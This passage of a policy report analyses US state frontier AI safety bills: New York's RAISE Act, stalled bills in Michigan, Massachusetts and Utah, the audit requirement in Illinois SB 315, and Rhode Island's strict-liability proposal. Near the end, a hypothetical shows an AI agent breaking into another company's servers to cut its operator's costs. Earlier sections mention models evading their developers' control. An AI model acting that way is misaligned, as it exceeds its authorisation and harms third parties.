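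The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed that New York can act against companies that fail to register but gave no details, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

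New York may also get some of the outside scrutiny that was lost when the sponsors dropped the audits. In November, Hochul opened a research center at Binghamton University. SUNY (2026), the state university system, had announced the center in January with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This expertise is useful to a small office, but the act gives the center no right to enter a company or test an unreleased model. It will therefore depend on published documents and whatever access developers allow.

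No adopted regulations had been found by December 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide published after the portal opened, cites only guidance from the department. In that guidance, the department asks for the summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so those for the first three months of 2027 will be due by the end of April. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office does not have to publish its first annual report, with anonymized incident totals, until 2028.

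## Bills that did not pass in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah

Legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah proposed duties much like those in California and New York, and a committee in each state advanced the bill. All three bills then stalled, as most bills do, and none is known to have had a floor vote in either chamber. There is little evidence of why they stalled, except in Utah.

### Michigan's two cost tests

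Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative from Springport, introduced HB 4668 on 24 June 2025, twelve days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that HB 4668 was similar to the New York bill and had support from both parties. Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, would have created felonies and mandatory prison sentences for people who use AI to commit crimes.

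The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) dealt with "critical risk", meaning more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or a serious crime committed by a model with limited human intervention. The bill counted cyberattacks that a human directed with a model's help, while California's law probably excludes them.

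Lightner's bill had no threshold in computing operations. It applied to a "large developer", a company that met two cost tests. The company must have developed at least one foundation model whose compute cost $5 million or more, and the models it developed in the preceding 12 months must have cost at least $100 million in compute altogether. Both figures used American cloud prices at the time of training. Six invented companies show how the tests work together:

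| Company | Models and their compute cost | $5 million test | $100 million test | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One model this year, $120 million | Met | Met | Yes |
| B | Three models this year, $50 million, $40 million and $15 million | Met | Met ($105 million) | Yes |
| C | One model this year, $90 million | Met | Not met | No |
| D | One model this year, $6 million | Met | Not met | No |
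| E | Thirty models this year, $4 million each | Not met | Met ($120 million) | No |
| F | One model 14 months ago, $150 million, and none since | Met | Not met | No |

SB 1047 would not have covered Company B, because the bill applied only where a single model cost more than $100 million. Company F shows a gap in the drafting. On a plain reading, it could keep selling a very large model without any duties, because it had not developed another one within the year.

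The $5 million test adds very little. A company that spent $100 million in a year could fail it only by spreading the money over at least 21 models, each costing under $5 million. The test also would not have brought in a newcomer with one cheap model, such as Company D. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, a report from a Lansing news service, wrongly joined the two tests with "or", which would have brought in all six companies. Gander Newsroom put the damage threshold at $100 million instead of $1 billion. Both errors made the bill look much harsher on small developers than it was.

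### Audits and whistleblowers in the Michigan bill

Michigan's bill would have required each large developer, from January 2026, to publish a safety protocol and follow it. Every 90 days, the developer would also have had to publish its conclusions about risk, including the capabilities of its most dangerous model, even if it had not released that model. It would have posted these on a public website, with redactions for trade secrets and security, whereas under California's law, developers send information about internal models to the state in confidence.

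The bill was weaker on accidents. It set no deadline for reporting them and only required the protocol to explain when and to whom the company would report them. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, the attorney general could also have sought a court order, which was the closest the bill came to New York's ban on dangerous releases.

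Every year, the developer would have had to hire a "reputable" outside auditor, give it access to the relevant records, and publish its report within 90 days. The auditor's team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of models. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its protocol and whether it had made false statements or improper redactions, and would have listed any passage too unclear to check. Listing unclear passages was a good idea because a company that writes its own rules has a reason to make them vague. But the auditor would not have judged whether the protocol was strict enough, and the bill would have let a developer choose an auditor that depended on it for other business. The bill also allowed almost no time to prepare, whereas the audits in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have started in 2030.

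The whistleblower rules covered more people than California's: all employees, corporate officers, and the contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks, as long as they did not know their report to the authorities was false. But the remedies were poor. An employee had only 90 days to sue and had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were about to make a protected report, a demanding standard that California places on the employer. The fine for breaking the rules was at most $500, though the employee could also recover damages and lost wages.

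### The argument in Lansing

A House committee heard the bill on 10 September 2025. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), the Michigan Chamber accepted that the concerns about misuse were real but called the requirements burdensome and impractical. It also warned of harm to open-source innovation and of a patchwork of state rules. MIRS quotes a supporter named Doris, who testified that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control" and that time to act was running out.

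The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. This objection to HB 4668 is weak because the bill's definition of a large developer does not depend on where a company trains its models, so a developer that left Michigan could still have owed the same duties if it offered its models there. The Chamber's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger, because a company would have had to produce quarterly reports for Michigan that no other state required in that form.

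Legiplex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*, a legislative tracker, shows that a committee reported the bill favourably on 11 September, and that the bill was referred again a week later and once more on 19 March 2026. LegiList's *HB 4668* also shows it in committee as of 19 March. No later action was known by December 2026, and the bill lapses when the two-year session ends. Lightner's bill stalled in the Michigan House even though her own party, the Republicans, controlled the chamber throughout the session.

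### Massachusetts's version of California's law

Senator Barry Finegold's original bill in Massachusetts, S. 37, was closer to SB 1047. According to the Legislature's summary, it would have required a "killswitch" for the highest-risk models that would also shut down their spinoffs. On 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, a joint committee on technology filed a replacement, S. 2630, without that requirement.

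The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) copies most of SB 53 nearly word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the $500 million revenue threshold, the ten subjects a frontier AI framework must cover, the 15-day reporting deadline and the $1 million maximum penalty. Its whistleblower section lets employees use "the hotline described in this section" but describes no hotline.

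The main difference between S. 2630 and California's law is that the attorney general would receive the incident reports and summaries of internal risk that go to the emergency office in California. The attorney general could act on this information. However, a company would be describing its accident to the office that decides whether to sue it, so its lawyers might keep the report as short as the law allows. The attorney general could also make regulations to implement and enforce the act, which brings the bill closer to New York's final law than to California's.

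The bill would also have created a trust fund for grants to AI companies, entrepreneurship programmes and research. If legislators funded it, the bill would also have created MassCompute, a public computing cluster modelled on CalCompute. *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), an announcement by the committee's Senate chair, Mike Moore, described MassCompute as the primary objective of Finegold's proposal. On this account, the catastrophic-risk rules were part of a bill to promote the state's economy.

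According to the Massachusetts Legislature's bill history, the committee reported S. 2630 on 16 October 2025, and the bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, which reviews bills that cost money. The bill is not known to have left that committee. The same text reappeared in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a proposed addition to a House bill. A later Senate proposal would have gone further by requiring developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Massachusetts had no known frontier AI law by December 2026.

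### Utah's two safety plans

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Herriman and a former sales manager at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The version that went to the full House, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow two plans.

The public safety plan was California's frontier AI framework under a different name and covered the same ten subjects. The child protection plan was new, and applied to any large frontier developer running a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The developer had to describe how it assessed and reduced the risk that the chatbot would do something to a minor that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.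 These harms included self-harm.

Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to report incidents of both kinds to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. Its list of critical safety incidents was broader than California's, including any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would have fit this wording more easily than California's, though the company could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

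The bill set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It would have let employees in any job report dangers to the state office and sue over retaliation, and let courts award double back pay. Fiefia told the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee on 27 January that he had already dropped a requirement for an outside audit.

*Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) describes that hearing, where Fiefia spoke about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Fiefia said that OpenAI, trying to keep up with a competitor, had rushed out the model Raine used. He later told the House that the company had not followed its own safety protocols. The family is suing OpenAI, and these are still allegations. If they are true, HB 286 would have been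 relevant, because it would have made a breach of the company's own plan punishable. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also testified for the bill and argued that the industry's only guiding principle was making money.

Andrew Wood of TechNet, a network of technology executives, replied that the bill confused two subjects and that combining them made parts of it unworkable. Child safety depends on the finished product, while the rules for frontier models deal with what a model can do. A chatbot's age checks, for example, matter to parents but have almost nothing to do with whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

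The bill partly addressed this objection by giving each danger its own definition and plan. Combining child protection with catastrophic risk caused a bigger problem in the rule about which companies were covered. The child protection plan applied only to companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in revenue. A company that built a companion chatbot on another company's model had no duties under the bill, even if millions of teenagers used the chatbot. Those thresholds make sense for catastrophic risk, but a small company's chatbot can harm a child as easily as a large company's can.

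The committee endorsed the bill by 8 votes to 0 with two members absent, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

### The White House memo and the end of HB 286

On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". It gave no legal argument and asked for no amendment. According to an unnamed source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and one official had told him that nothing he could do would satisfy them.

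In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay, a child-safety advocate in Utah, blamed the memo for the bill's failure. But the House had "circled" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold, on 5 February, a week before the memo, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) wrongly places the hold a few days after the memo. The memo therefore cannot have caused the hold, although the private talks might have. The memo could still explain why the House never took the bill up again.

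Legislative leaders had their own objections to HB 286. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore objected that it regulated a widely applicable technology instead of a specific product. The California Chamber of Commerce and Newsom had made the same argument against SB 1047, and it is no stronger against the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286 than it was against SB 1047.

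Schultz also said he understood the administration's concern about states telling the federal government what to do on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). HB 286 placed no duties on the federal government, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact anything that would endanger national security. Trade associations had complained that SB 53 would leave a state office holding sensitive summaries, which would have applied better to HB 286. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told KUER that the White House had raised national security, but he did not explain how (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

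A group of bereaved parents wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to revive the bill. They had some reason to expect federal officials to listen as well, since Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The House instead returned HB 286 to its Rules Committee on 3 March. Three days later it struck the enacting clause, the formula that gives a bill legal force, and BillTrack50 lists the bill among those the House did not pass. The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died there.

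Another of Fiefia's bills did reach the Senate, but failed there. HB 438, which legislative leaders supported, would have set rules for chatbots used by minors and did not address catastrophic risk. TechNet had suggested separating child safety from frontier models, as this bill did. PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* records that the House passed the bill 68 to 1 in February and the Senate voted it down 15 to 12 on 5 March.

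### What the Republican sponsors show

Two Republicans wrote frontier AI bills that used most of the same tools as the Democrats' bills, so support for such bills is not limited to one party. Lightner's bill was stricter than California's law in several ways. In early March 2026, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge; State Republicans Push Back* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* told conservatives not to confuse Utah's bill with European regulation or "speech policing".

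The people who stopped HB 286, or at least declined to rescue it, were also Republicans. Utah's Republicans were divided, with legislators and parents worried about children on one side, and the White House, the legislature's leaders and people who wanted the state to regulate only uses of AI on the other. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said that regulation should be left to the states, but he spoke most strongly about sexualized chatbots for children, not weapons or cyberattacks. This makes it hard to know how much of the Republican support for HB 286 was support for rules on catastrophic risk. A bill with only the public safety plan would have shown this more clearly.

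The polls are inconclusive. A January survey by Public Opinion Strategies, which Deseret News obtained, found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of the bill. But people readily agree with safety measures when a pollster describes them one at a time, and few respondents will have thought about the costs. A survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, found that 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, but 80% thought monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job.

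Fiefia's election is somewhat better evidence. On 23 June 2026 he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and by November he was senator-elect. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he openly attacked AI companies' political spending during the campaign. Voters may have preferred him for other reasons, but defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning the nomination.

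Three stalled bills are weak evidence about why such bills fail, and strictness alone does not explain the outcomes. Michigan's bill required annual audits and stalled, but Illinois later enacted an audit requirement. Massachusetts's bill also stalled, although it was almost a copy of a law that had just passed in California and Democrats controlled both legislatures. Nobody had to explain publicly why either bill stopped. A crowded calendar, the cost of MassCompute or a committee chair's indifference could each have been enough. The dispute in Utah is better documented, but nobody can say whether the House would have passed the bill without the memo.

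### Fiefia's plan to try again

Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the 2027 session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said in December 2026 that Utah lawmakers were considering whether to require audits, as his bill had until he removed that provision in January, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Governor Cox may be more supportive this time. The Salt Lake Tribune reported in September that he was calling for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. In the same newspaper, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described the state's programme for testing AI products under supervision.

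At the same December event, Fiefia said that states should keep authority over issues like children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, the public safety plan in his own bill would be a matter for Congress. He might reasonably answer that Utah should act until Congress does, and he told the audience he was not confident Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

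## Illinois's SB 315 and the dispute over outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of the text follows California's SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act, but Illinois also requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators in California and New York had dropped audits from their bills in 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no comparable duty in either state's law.

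### From HB 3506 to SB 315

Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat from Buffalo Grove, had proposed audits in February 2025 in Illinois HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. As introduced, the bill applied to any developer that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. It would have required these developers to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish a risk assessment every 90 days that also covered their unreleased models, and hire a "reputable" auditor every year. Michigan's bill, which came four months later, had much the same design.

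HB 3506 also listed models evading their developer's control as a danger. Didech's bill included this idea when SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing, although CSIS traced the idea to SB 53.

A House committee approved HB 3506 on 20 March 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB3506* (2025). MLex's *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor* reports that technology companies and other business groups opposed a bill, probably HB 3506. Didech replaced the bill's whole text twice, but on 11 April it went back to the House Rules Committee, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025). His later bill, HB 4705 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*), kept the audits and, like Utah's bill, combined frontier models with child safety.

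The bill that succeeded had started as something else. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*, SB 315 made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans when a senator introduced it in January 2025. In May 2026, with about two weeks of the session left, Senate Democrats announced eight AI bills, and SB 315 received an entirely new text. Senator Bill Cunningham said the aim was a "de facto national standard", as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. (Cunningham had also introduced SB 3444, a rival bill that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits.)

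Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315 in the Senate, and Didech took it through the House. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The House voted on 27 May, two weeks after the announcement.

### Why the audits survived

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will have to pay for audits, both testified for the bill (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which in August 2025 had asked California to accept European or federal commitments in place of state requirements. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that matching state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel" (quoted in Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that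 aims to mitigate risks*).

Niedermeyer testified before SB 315 had its new text, so she was not addressing this audit clause. OpenAI later praised accountability and national consistency but did not defend audits in particular. Anthropic came closer to defending them, saying that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. OpenAI may have accepted the audit requirement to get a third state law that closely matched the other two.

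The opposition to the audits came from groups representing other companies, including TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. As Didech himself argued, opponents have a harder time convincing legislators that a duty is unworkable when two of the main companies subject to it say they can accept it.

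The sponsors also made concessions on the bill's drafting. On 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". A week later, amendments specified who could be an auditor, what the audit had to include and how companies could protect their secrets. The amendments also delayed some duties from 2027 to 2028, and Curran became a co-sponsor. According to Schweikert, the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had requested the changes.

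New York's final law requires no audits. The sponsors dropped an audit requirement before the legislature voted in June 2025, so the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is wrong that New York passed the requirement and then removed it in negotiations. Dougherty is also wrong that New York requires one audit when a company first becomes large enough.

### The other duties and their start dates

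The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. Dougherty gives 2028 as the start date for the whole law and $1 million as the damage threshold, which the statute sets at $1 billion.

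From 2027, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The report goes to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Some summaries of the Illinois rule mistakenly give California's 15-day deadline.

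Starting in 2027, developers must also publish transparency reports. Large developers must send summaries of internal risk to the emergency agency every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also register each year and pay a share of the agency's costs. As in New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 315 protects whistleblowers better than New York does. Like California's, its special rules cover only employees who work on critical safety incidents, but the act also amends Illinois's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models.

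As in California, a company may follow an equivalent federal rule instead if the state designates one. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### How an audit will work

Every large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor once a year. For a company that first qualifies after the start of 2028, this requirement begins 90 days after it qualifies. For example, a company that has already trained a frontier model and first earns more than $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and the requirement applies to it from about 1 April. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

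The company chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Curran's neighbour would therefore probably not qualify, but the state does not license or approve auditors.

The act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a consulting contract may not, so a firm that earns millions from advising a developer on other matters might still be able to audit it. The auditor has to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, and its procedures for managing those conflicts.

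The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act mentions only "materials", so an auditor probably could not demand to test the model itself.

The auditor then judges whether the company has substantially complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. Section 10 does not cover incident reports or the treatment of whistleblowers, although a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. If the auditor finds a material deviation, it must describe and explain the deviation and add any recommendations for better compliance. The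 auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. If either office asks to see the report, the company may still redact it. The attorney general could presumably demand the full version in a lawsuit.

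A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The company does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model. But a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, so the attorney general could sue for a penalty and use the report as evidence. A company that hires no auditor faces the same maximum penalties.

The audit clause changed a good deal between Didech's first bill and the enacted law:

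| Subject | HB 3506 as introduced in 2025 | SB 315 as enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company covered | Has trained a model with at least $100 million of compute | Has trained a frontier model and had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
| Auditor's independence | "Reputable" third party | No financial interest either way, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Vague passages in the company's own rules | Auditor must list them | No specific duty |
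| Internal controls | No specific duty | Detailed assessment |
| Publication | Within 90 days | Within 30 days, with a summary |
| Attorney general's access on request | Full version | Redacted version |

The enacted law is better on independence and speed, but Didech's first bill gave the state more information. The rules on what a company may redact follow California's, but if the attorney general sees the same redacted version as everyone else, it is hard to tell whether the company has withheld secrets or merely embarrassing information.

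### Compliance with a framework and the safety of a model

The audit checks whether a company does what it promised and meets its other duties under section 10, but not whether its model is safe.

Suppose a company's framework says it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. A new model scores 75%, the company releases it, and the auditor confirms that the company followed its framework. The auditor does not have to ask whether 80% was a sensible limit, or whether a model that scores 75% could help someone make a weapon. If a more cautious company sets its limit at 50% and releases a model that scores 55%, it gets a worse report than the first company, even though its model answered fewer questions correctly.

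This gives companies a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague. SB 315 lacks HB 3506's check on vague passages, and neither the auditor nor the state can make a company strengthen a weak framework.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. He wants outside experts to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release, which would be much closer to the role SB 1047's supporters wanted for the state. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called audits and disclosure "foundational safeguards" but worried that such modest standards might become the long-term norm.

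### The case for mandatory audits

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to obey its own framework, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether it does. A framework might promise that engineers will test each model before using it widely inside the company, or that only a few people can copy the weights. No published document proves that the developer kept either promise. Without an audit, the attorney general has to wait for a leak, a whistleblower or an accident to reveal a violation.

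The same problem affects what companies report about their models' dangers. Wisor testified that three of the leading developers had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Such a warning is easier to trust than a reassuring result, because the company wants to sell the model. An auditor under SB 315 could check that the company ran the tests it had promised and reported the results honestly, but would not redo the tests.

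Voluntary checks are a poor substitute for mandatory audits because the company can restrict them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 315, a company can control how an auditor reads a document, but it cannot withhold one that the auditor reasonably needs or skip the audit in a bad year.

Didech gave weaker examples at the signing. He said the harms were not theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water utility. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a shooting by a person whom a chatbot encouraged, however many people die. It covers an attack on a utility only if the attack is large enough and the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

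### Too few auditors and no settled standards

In The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, objected that no American company is "accredited or credentialed" to audit frontier models. Wisor replied that specialists that already evaluate AI models could do the work, as could traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG. The two positions are largely compatible, since a firm can be competent without a credential even if outsiders would find it hard to judge its competence.

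The specialist firms know how to test a model but may never have audited a large company's internal controls, while accounting firms have the opposite problem. The act allows for this by letting an auditor contract technical experts instead of employing them. Few auditors will be needed, since perhaps a dozen companies will have to be audited. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

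The lack of standards is a more serious objection. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a Senate committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Much of this concern would apply better to an audit of whether an AI system is safe than to one of whether a company followed its own framework. An auditor does not need a national standard for safe AI to check whether a company ran the tests listed in its framework.

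But many promises are less precise. If a company promises "robust" safeguards in its framework, one auditor may be satisfied with a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests while another expects 99.9%. Auditors also have to decide how many records to sample and when a deviation is "material". The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades defining it. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards yet, and the act does not direct any agency to write them.

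So the first reports will probably be hard to compare. That is a good reason to treat them cautiously, but not necessarily to delay requiring audits. Auditors have little incentive to develop standards for a service that nobody has to buy, and the published reports must describe their methods, so others can criticize and improve them.

### Cost, small companies and secrets

Kudon told the Senate committee that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. This objection is mostly wrong, because a company with revenue of $500 million or less does not need an audit. He answered that $500 million is not much money in a fast-growing industry. A successful start-up could pass that figure within a few years, but it could then afford an auditor.

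He had more reason to worry about start-ups that adapt open models. Because the compute threshold also counts the original training run, a small company that adapts a very large open model for lawyers might own a frontier model, even if its own fine-tuning used little compute. It is unclear whether this makes the company a frontier developer, since the act defines that as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". If it does, the company would have to file a basic transparency report and incident reports, but it still wouldn't need an audit.

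Kudon also complained that Illinois had broken the principle that the three states should share the same framework. The audit adds a cost that the other two states do not impose, but it does not require a company to behave differently in each state. Most companies will presumably use one framework nationwide, so an auditor hired for Illinois will check much of what California and New York also require. Officials in those states can read the published report without passing their own audit law.

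Letting outsiders see unredacted documents carries some risk, because an auditor's notes on how a company protects its weights would be valuable to a thief. The rules on copying and on-site reading reduce this risk. Any working papers that reach the state are also exempt from its public records law. But these protections can weaken the audit, since an auditor who cannot take notes may struggle to document a complicated failure or defend a critical finding later.

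### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different firm the next year. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor would still want to be hired again. Because there are so few potential clients, losing one could badly hurt a specialist firm.

Other industries have long had this problem. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barring those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. SB 315 does not set up inspections of auditors or mention consulting.

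The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

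The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a judgement about whether a company substantially followed a 40-page framework is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke from a chimney. Enforcement in Gujarat was also weak, and large accounting firms have reputations to protect. Even so, the experiment suggests that audits can change what companies do, and that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Under SB 315, the company does both. Illinois already charges large developers for administering the act, so legislators could later amend it to have the state assign the auditors and pay them from a similar fund.

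## Proposals on who pays for a catastrophe

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let the state fine developers that break their rules, but do not provide compensation for victims of a catastrophe. Illinois's SB 315, for example, creates no right for private citizens to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Victims would have to rely on each state's ordinary tort law. Legislators in Rhode Island proposed making AI developers easier to sue, while bills in California and Illinois would have given developers legal protection.

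### Negligence and strict liability

The usual rule is negligence, which requires a victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A developer that tested its model as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect owes nothing, even if the model later causes enormous damage.

Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes even if it took every precaution. For example, a demolition company that breaks a neighbour's windows with dynamite generally has to pay for them, because courts consider blasting so dangerous that whoever does it should bear the cost.

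The choice between the two rules matters a great deal for frontier models because courts have had almost no opportunity to decide what a careful AI developer does. A victim would also need evidence of what happened inside the company. The frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish may help. A company that broke its own framework will struggle to argue that it was careful, although one that followed a lax framework can cite its compliance in its defence.

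### Rhode Island's strict-liability bill

Senator Victoria Gu, a Democrat who chairs the Rhode Island Senate's committee on AI, introduced S 358 in 2025 with eight other Democrats. Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House version, H 5224. In What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, Gu said the legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", which occur when a system does something harmful that its user never intended.

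The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), used SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for a covered model. It set no minimum for the harm, so it applied to a single broken machine as well as a catastrophe. The developer would have been strictly liable to an injured person if:

- the person was not a user of the model;
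- the model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligent, a crime or an intentional wrong if an adult human did it; and
- neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent breaks into another company's servers and runs the retailer's software there. The retailer had no reason to expect this. Under negligence law, the other company would have to prove that the model's developer had been careless. The Rhode Island bill would require it to prove only what the agent did and what damage followed.

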